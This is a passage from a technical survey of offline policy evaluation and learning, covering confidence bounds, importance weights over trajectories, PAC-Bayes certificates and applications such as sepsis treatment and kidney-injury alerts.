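*Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (Molitor, 2026) extends this to a fixed list of m policies. Each policy gets a confidence sequence with upper and lower bounds at an error rate of δ/m. The analyst drops a policy when its upper bound falls below another policy's lower bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the bounds hold at once, however often the analyst checks them. In that case the best policy is never dropped, and the remaining policy's lower bound is a valid lower bound on its value.

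If the best policy leads the second best by Δ, the number of records needed to isolate it grows roughly in proportion to 1/Δ², and only with the logarithm of m. This assumes that the variance of the weighted rewards doesn't keep growing, as it could if the logging policy gradually stopped trying some actions.

Stopping early saves the most records when the planned study was longer than necessary. Molitor simulated ten policies and calculated the fixed sample size that would identify the best one 90% of the time if it led by an assumed margin. When the true lead was 25% larger than assumed, the sequential method needed about 20% fewer records on average. When the true lead was two to three times as large as assumed, it needed about 60–80% fewer.

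Molitor also reanalysed an experiment in Kenya and Nigeria that tested ways of discouraging people from sharing misinformation. It had 15,292 participants and eight options, including a control. The method ruled out video training and one set of fact-checking tips after about 1,000 participants, and the control only after about 13,000. Three options remained: a prompt to think about accuracy, tips from Facebook and a pledge. The original study had named the first two as the most effective. Because three options remained, a rule of deploying only a uniquely identified winner would have led to no deployment.

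### Weights that multiply

When one decision affects the next, the unit of data is a *trajectory*, the whole sequence of states, actions and rewards for one patient or one visitor. Its *return* is the total reward, rescaled here to lie between 0 and 1. The importance weight is the probability of the trajectory under the target policy divided by its probability under the logging policy. The environment's own probabilities, such as how a patient responds to a drug, appear in both and cancel. What remains is a product over the T steps:

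W = [ π(A₁ | S₁) / μ(A₁ | S₁) ] × … × [ π(A_T | S_T) / μ(A_T | S_T) ].

The weight times the return has mean V(π), so every bound for single decisions applies with trajectories in place of records. But the weight is the product of the ratios at each step, so it can be very large. A ratio of 2 at each of 20 steps gives a weight of 2²⁰, or 1,048,576.

In the table, the logging policy chooses between two actions by coin toss at each of 20 steps. At each step, the target policy chooses its preferred action with the probability shown.

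| Target policy's probability of its preferred action | Largest weight | Approximate effective sample size from 10,000 trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 6.7 | 8,200 |
| 0.75 | 3,325 | 115 |
| 1 | 1,048,576 | 0.01 |

In the last row, about 99% of logs contain no trajectory that follows the target policy throughout. For those logs the estimate is 0, however good the policy is. Weighting each reward only by the actions taken up to that point helps with early rewards but not with a reward at the last step, such as survival.

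### Capping the weighted return

Thomas and colleagues faced this problem in their test with the simulated car. The ratio at each of the 20 steps could be as high as nearly 3, so the largest possible weighted return was over a billion, but the largest among the 100,000 recorded trajectories was about 316. The empirical Bernstein inequality depends on the possible maximum and gave a lower bound of −129,703. Anderson's inequality gave 0.055 because it uses the observed maximum instead.

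Their own method clips each weighted return at a cap c and applies the empirical Bernstein inequality to the results. A cap of about 100 worked best and gave the 0.154 reported earlier. They choose c with one-twentieth of the trajectories and compute the bound on the rest, to avoid tuning c on the data the bound uses. The theorem also allows trajectories from several logging policies, with a different cap for each if necessary.

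They then tried the method on a marketing problem, using a simulator trained on data from a large company's website. A policy chose between two groups of advertisements up to 20 times per visitor. The existing policy earned about 0.0765 clicks per visitor and the new one about 0.086, or 12% more. With 2 million trajectories the 95% lower bound was 0.077, just enough to certify an improvement, and with 5 million it was 0.0803. The site had hundreds of thousands of visitors a day, so it could realistically collect a log of this size, though few hospitals could.

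Newer inequalities need less data. In a simulation by Waudby-Smith and colleagues with single decisions and a fixed sample size, betting intervals were much narrower than those from this capped bound. The betting method requires only that weighted returns be non-negative, so it also works for trajectories, but multiplying weights across steps still adds noise.

### Proposing a policy and testing it

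In a second 2015 paper, Thomas and colleagues turned the bound into a method for improving a policy. The method uses one-fifth of the trajectories to find a candidate policy and the other four-fifths to test it once. The search uses the smaller part to predict which policies would pass the test, then picks the one with the highest estimated value among them. With little data, the search tends to find policies that have high estimated values on the smaller part and then fail the test. One remedy is to consider only mixtures of the new policy and the original one, with the proportions set by cross-validation.

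On the car problem, the method with the capped bound never changed the policy when it had only 50 trajectories. It improved the policy with 900, or with 400 when it used mixtures. A version that replaced the exact test with a bootstrap test needed the least data, and in repeated use it found improvements with as few as 50 trajectories. The observed error rate was below 0.6% on the car problem for every version, and zero on a small grid puzzle and the marketing problem. The permitted rate was 5%, so even the approximate tests were conservative here, but this is not guaranteed on other problems.

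The method can also run in a loop, in which each policy that passes collects the next batch of trajectories. On the car problem, with 200 trajectories and the approximate tests, the loop reached an average return of 0.70 to 0.86, compared with about 0.60 for a single large batch from the original policy. The loop does better because later candidates resemble the policies that collected the newer data, so their weights are smaller.

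But δ applies to each round separately, so over k rounds the chance of accepting at least one policy below the threshold can be as high as kδ. The version that Thomas and colleagues recommend also reuses old test trajectories, which influenced the policies now under test. They argue that the resulting bias is small compared with how conservative the exact bound is. This is plausible, but with reuse the exact guarantee holds only until the first change of policy.

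### Avoiding products of weights

A further assumption can remove the product altogether. Suppose the recorded state at each step contains everything from the past that affects the future, which is the *Markov property*. A policy's value then depends only on how often it reaches each state and what it does there. The analyst can weight the reward at step h by a *marginalised* weight,

d_h^π(s, a) / d_h^μ(s, a),

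the probability of being in state s and taking action a at step h under the target policy, divided by the same probability under the logging policy. If the actions in the coin-toss example did not affect later states, this ratio would be at most 2 at every step, including the twentieth.

Unlike the propensities, these ratios are unknown even if the analyst designed the logging policy, because they depend on how the environment moves between states. The analyst has to estimate them, so the exact proofs no longer apply. The Markov property may also fail. If a hospital's records omit a lasting side effect, two patients in the same recorded state may have different prospects because of their earlier treatment.

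Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, study an estimator that needs no explicit weights. It uses counts from the log to estimate how often each action leads from one state to another and what reward follows, then calculates the target policy's value in the resulting model. Its large-sample variance is a sum over steps that contains the squared marginalised ratios, so the variance can avoid the exponential growth shown in the table. To get an interval, the researchers generate many artificial logs from the fitted model, repeat the estimate on each and measure how much the results vary.

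Unlike trajectory weights, this method can use fragments of trajectories, but it requires a finite number of states and actions and a log that can contain every state–action pair the target policy would reach. Its guarantee is also only asymptotic, so the intervals can miss the true value too often when the log is short. In a game where an agent walks along a cliff, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value in 72% of trials with 50 trajectories, 88% with 200 and 95% with 500. Intervals from resampling whole trajectories contained it in 93% of trials with 50 trajectories, but their average width was 944, in a game where the reward is normally −1 for a step and −50 for a fall.

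One of the two methods in *PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025) trains a simulator on half of the log, runs the target policy in it and corrects the average simulated return with real, weighted trajectories from the other half. Errors in the simulator therefore don't bias the estimate, and the intervals are valid in large samples if the importance weights are bounded. However, the correction multiplies each trajectory's whole real return by its weight and subtracts only the simulated return for its starting state, so even a perfect simulator would leave most of the noise from the weights. The researchers sometimes cap the weights at the square root of the sample size, which causes a bias that their theory doesn't account for.

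Their other method gives an interval for patients who start in one particular state. It needs smoothness assumptions, and its theorem guarantees coverage of the difference between one real return and one simulated return, not of the policy's value. For example, if survival counts as 1 and death as 0, and 96% of patients survive, an interval containing only 1 is right for 96% of patients but does not contain the average of 0.96.

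### The sepsis study

The best-known medical use of these methods is *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018). It used hospital records to learn a policy for choosing doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) every four hours. The researchers built 500 models and selected the policy with the highest 95% lower bound, computed by bootstrapping a self-normalised estimate. They then evaluated that policy on patient records from a second database.

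The highest of 500 separate lower bounds is not guaranteed to hold at its stated confidence level. Testing the chosen policy on the second database addresses that problem, but not the length of the trajectories. Three days of treatment contain 18 decisions. If doctors independently agreed with a deterministic policy 70% of the time at each decision, only about 16 patients in 10,000 would have received the recommended treatment throughout. Letting the policy choose other doses with a small probability makes more of the importance weights non-zero, but most of them stay tiny.

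*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) uses sepsis treatment to illustrate this danger and recommends checking the effective sample size before trusting such an estimate. A bootstrap can't make up for a small effective sample size. Komorowski and colleagues also had to estimate the doctors' propensities and assume unconfoundedness.

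## How much have PAC-Bayes certificates guaranteed in experiments?

Most experiments on PAC-Bayes certificates use logs simulated from classification data, as the earlier tests of bounds for fixed policies did. This lets researchers compare each certificate with the learned policy's true value.

### Turning labelled images into a log

The learning experiments that Sakhi and colleagues published in 2024 use the usual setup. For one dataset, MNIST, they trained a logging policy on 3,000 of the 60,000 labelled training images of handwritten digits. For each of the other 57,000 images, this policy drew one of the ten digits at random, favouring the likelier ones. The reward was 1 if the digit was correct and 0 otherwise. They then trained new policies on the resulting log and measured their value on 10,000 separate test images.

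This test bed leaves out most of the problems of real logs. The propensities are known exactly, and the logged choices depended on nothing outside the recorded image. The logging policy gives every digit some probability, and the test images come from the same population as the logged ones. The experiments can therefore show how tight the bounds are when their assumptions hold, but not whether the assumptions hold in a hospital's records.

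The rewards are also unusually favourable. The label determines them, so one action always succeeds and a perfect policy is worth 1. In an online shop, even the best product choice may rarely lead to a sale. Suppose a log has 57,000 records and every matching record has a weight of 10. For one fixed policy, the logarithmic smoothing bound is about 3% below the true value if the policy always earns a reward, but nearly 30% below it if the policy earns a reward in only 1% of cases.

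The earlier experiments use a single log from one logging policy, but companies tend to retrain a policy, deploy it and then train again on all the data collected so far. *Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing* (Haddouche and Sakhi, 2026) extends the smoothing method to this cycle.

### Guaranteed improvement and true improvement

The *guaranteed improvement* of a learned policy is its certified value minus the logging policy's value, L(π̂) − V(μ). Its *true improvement* is V(π̂) − V(μ). For example, if the logging policy has a value of 0.50 and the learned policy has a certified value of 0.60 and a true value of 0.70, the guaranteed improvement is 0.10 and the true improvement is 0.20. Whenever the bound holds, the true improvement is at least as large as the guaranteed one.

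The guaranteed improvement can easily be negative. For example, a learner that returned the logging policy would have a true improvement of 0, but its certificate would normally be somewhat below the logging policy's value. The guaranteed improvement is positive only if the learner finds a policy whose estimated gain is larger than the penalty.

In 2023, Sakhi and colleagues tested how tight PAC-Bayes bounds were on four datasets: FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing), EMNIST-b (handwritten characters), and NUS-WIDE-128 and Mediamill, in which an item can have several correct labels. They trained the logging policy on 5% of each training set and centred a Gaussian prior on its parameters. They also varied the logging policy from choosing labels almost uniformly to choosing them almost deterministically. For each bound, they searched for the posterior with the highest certificate at δ = 0.05.

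A slightly tightened form of the bound behind London and Sandler's method never certified an improvement with either of the two policy classes tested. On some datasets it certified a value no higher than 0, a guarantee that requires no data. The Catoni-type bound certified an improvement in most settings, but sometimes failed to on FashionMNIST and EMNIST-b when the logging policy was close to deterministic. The Bernstein-type bound with a baseline of 1/2 certified an improvement in every setting.

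The Bernstein-type bound benefits from a confident logging policy because its penalty depends on the average squared weight. With ten labels and uniform logging, a deterministic policy has a weight of 10 on each record that matches its choice, and an average squared weight of 10. If the logging policy gave the chosen label a probability of 0.8, both figures would be 1.25. The Catoni-type bound doesn't use this information, so with propensities capped from below at 0.1, it allows for a variance of nearly ten times the policy's value in both cases. The Bernstein-type bound loses its advantage under near-uniform logging, where the Catoni-type bound gave the better guarantee on NUS-WIDE-128.

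In these experiments, a confident logging policy is usually also a good one, which leaves less room to improve on it. But the penalty doesn't disappear as the logging policy improves. Haddouche and Sakhi point out that a variance-like term in the guarantee for logarithmic smoothing stays above zero even if the logging policy is the best in the class.

### How much of the possible improvement the bounds certified

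The 2024 experiments replaced Mediamill with MNIST and compared five PAC-Bayes bounds in 200 scenarios (four datasets, five logging policies per dataset, and ten repetitions of each combination). The logs had between 57,000 and 153,700 records, and the number of actions ranged from 10 to 81. The policies were linear but had many parameters, from 7,840 weights on MNIST to 36,848 on EMNIST-b. For every bound, the researchers tuned λ over a grid of 100 values, with the usual correction.

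They expressed each improvement as a share of the ideal improvement, 1 − V(μ), which only a policy that was always right would achieve. Sakhi and colleagues report these averages:

| Bound that the learner maximised | Guaranteed improvement | True improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing | 7.78% | 29.44% |
| Capped propensities, Catoni-type | 14.48% | 28.13% |
| Capped propensities with baseline 1/2, Bernstein-type | 21.28% | 33.64% |
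| Implicit exploration | 24.74% | 36.70% |
| Linear logarithmic smoothing | 26.31% | 36.76% |

For a logging policy worth 0.50, the last row would correspond to a certificate of about 0.63 and a true value of about 0.68. On average, the certificate guaranteed a little over 70% of the true improvement. Linear policies can't reach the ideal because they can't label every image correctly, so the learned policies achieved a larger share of the improvement available to them than of the ideal improvement.

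The bounds with the best guarantees don't always produce the best policies, as the table shows, although they reliably did in the 2023 experiments. Exponential smoothing guaranteed about half as much as the Catoni-type bound but led to slightly better policies. Logarithmic smoothing and implicit exploration produced policies of almost identical value, although logarithmic smoothing guaranteed 1.6 percentage points more. This advantage was clearest on MNIST and FashionMNIST and small on the other two datasets.

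The comparison doesn't include the simplest alternative, which is to train on part of the log and certify the result on the rest. A rough calculation suggests it would have been competitive. Suppose the logging policy chose uniformly among ten digits, and a learner used half of the 57,000 records to find a policy that is right 80% of the time. Logarithmic smoothing on the other half would typically certify a value of about 0.76, which guarantees an improvement of 0.66 over the logging policy's 0.10. The true improvement would be 0.70. However, a policy trained on half the log might be worse than one trained on all of it.

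### Neural networks and a learned prior

Flynn and colleagues compared PAC-Bayes with held-out bounds using neural networks. They turned four classification datasets with 10 or 11 labels into logs and trained networks with two hidden layers of 200 units, or roughly 44,000 to 55,000 weights. For the PAC-Bayes bound, they learned the prior from the first half of each log and computed the bound on the second.

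The final bound used the kl inequality because it had given the highest certificates and the best policies in simpler simulations. In those simulations, the certificates fell quickly as the number of actions rose from 2 to 50, while increasing the number of context features over the same range had less effect. The logging policy was uniform, so each extra action made the importance weights larger, whereas an extra feature only added parameters for the learner to fit.

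The two competing methods trained a network with a conventional penalty, either on the sample variance, as in counterfactual risk minimisation, or on large network weights. Both certified the network with a held-out bound. With uniform logging, the PAC-Bayes method gave higher certificates than both competitors, and its policies earned rewards similar to theirs. It also gave higher certificates with a more informative logging policy, except on one dataset, where its certificate was about the same as the variance-penalised method's.

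The best result was on PenDigits, a dataset of digits written with an electronic pen, where the learned policy had an expected reward of 0.94 and a certificate of 0.91. Covering-number bounds like the one Swaminathan and Joachims proved would almost certainly be uninformative for networks of this size. The learned prior is probably much of the reason the certificate was so close to the expected reward.

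A tight certificate does not necessarily guarantee a large improvement. A certificate of 0.91 guarantees an improvement of 0.81 over a policy that picks one of ten digits at random, but no improvement over a system that already gets 92% of the digits right.

### Better weights or better bounds?

Researchers usually introduce a new way of shrinking importance weights together with a new bound, so a better result could come from either. *Unified PAC-Bayesian Study of Pessimism for Offline Policy Learning* (Aouali, Brunel and colleagues, 2024) separated the two effects on MNIST and FashionMNIST.

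They first trained a policy by optimising each of four PAC-Bayes bounds, with the same capped propensities in every bound. Their own bound produced the best policies unless the logging policy was close to uniform. But all four bounds, including London and Sandler's, produced policies that were better than the logging policy. London and Sandler's bound had certified no improvement on FashionMNIST in the 2023 experiments, so an analyst who used it and switched policies only when the guaranteed improvement was positive would have missed a real gain.

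A second experiment compared four ways of modifying the weights, using the paper's own bound for all of them. Capped propensities, implicit exploration and exponential smoothing led to policies of about the same value. The harmonic correction, which replaces a weight W with W/((1 − λ)W + λ), led to somewhat worse policies. These results suggest that the large gain earlier work credited to exponential smoothing in a similar setting may have come from the bound introduced alongside it.

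Exponential smoothing's low guarantee in the comparison of five bounds was probably due to its bound and not to its weights. The bound limited errors in both directions, and Aouali and colleagues acknowledge that two-sided bounds of this type can be loose for some logging policies.

Their experiments measure only the true rewards of the learned policies. In the second experiment, they set λ to the value that made the bound tightest on the log, which their theorem doesn't allow, so the bounds would not be valid certificates. They also trained policies using a heuristic with fixed weights on the bound's penalty terms. The heuristic produced better policies than optimising the bound did, possibly because optimising the bound required noisy simulations. For weights that are linear in the policy's probabilities, which need less simulation, the two did about equally well. An analyst who plans to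 certify the policy on held-out records can therefore choose a training objective based on the policies it produces, whether or not it gives a valid bound.

### How much there is to gain

The artificial logs left much room for improvement. A policy that guesses MNIST digits at random has a value of 0.10, while a linear classifier trained on correct labels reaches about 0.90. Real systems have often been tuned for years, so the next improvement may be only a few hundredths.

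In the running example, suppose training produces a policy that chooses B almost everywhere, with an estimated value of 0.60 and a KL divergence of 50 from the prior. If the logging policy is worth 0.45, linear logarithmic smoothing with a well-chosen λ can certify an improvement from about 22,000 records. If action A instead succeeds 55% of the time, the logging policy is worth 0.555 and the analyst needs about 280,000 records. The number of records needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the gain, so a gain a third as large takes about nine times as many, or slightly more.

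A better prior can make up for much of this. If a prior learned from half the log cuts the KL divergence to 2, as in the earlier example, and the policy's estimated value stays at 0.60, a log of about 53,000 records is enough to certify the smaller gain.

### The kidney-injury alerts

A learned rule had very little room to improve outcomes in the trial of kidney-injury alerts that Ishikawa and Tamano analysed in 2026. Their method, PROWL, learned which patients' doctors should receive an electronic alert. Averaged over 30 different splits of the patients into training and held-out groups, the best learned rule had a "certified value" of 0.904, compared with 0.905 for never sending an alert and 0.900 for always sending one.

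"Certified" has a narrower meaning here than in the other experiments. The reported values are held-out estimates of the corrected reward described earlier, which is the lowest reward under any permitted weighting of the outcomes. They account for disagreement about the weights but not for sampling error, so the figure of 0.904 is not a finite-sample lower bound and has no corresponding δ.

The missing penalty could be much larger than the differences between the policies. Suppose a held-out group had 3,000 patients and a fair coin had decided whether each patient's doctor received an alert. With plain importance weights, Hoeffding's inequality would subtract about 0.045 from the estimate for one fixed rule, leaving a bound of about 0.86. Averaging over 30 splits would not remove this uncertainty, because every split draws on the same patients. If a learned rule were 0.001 better than never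 alerting, certifying that gain with the same inequality would take about 6 million patients, even if the value of never alerting were known exactly.
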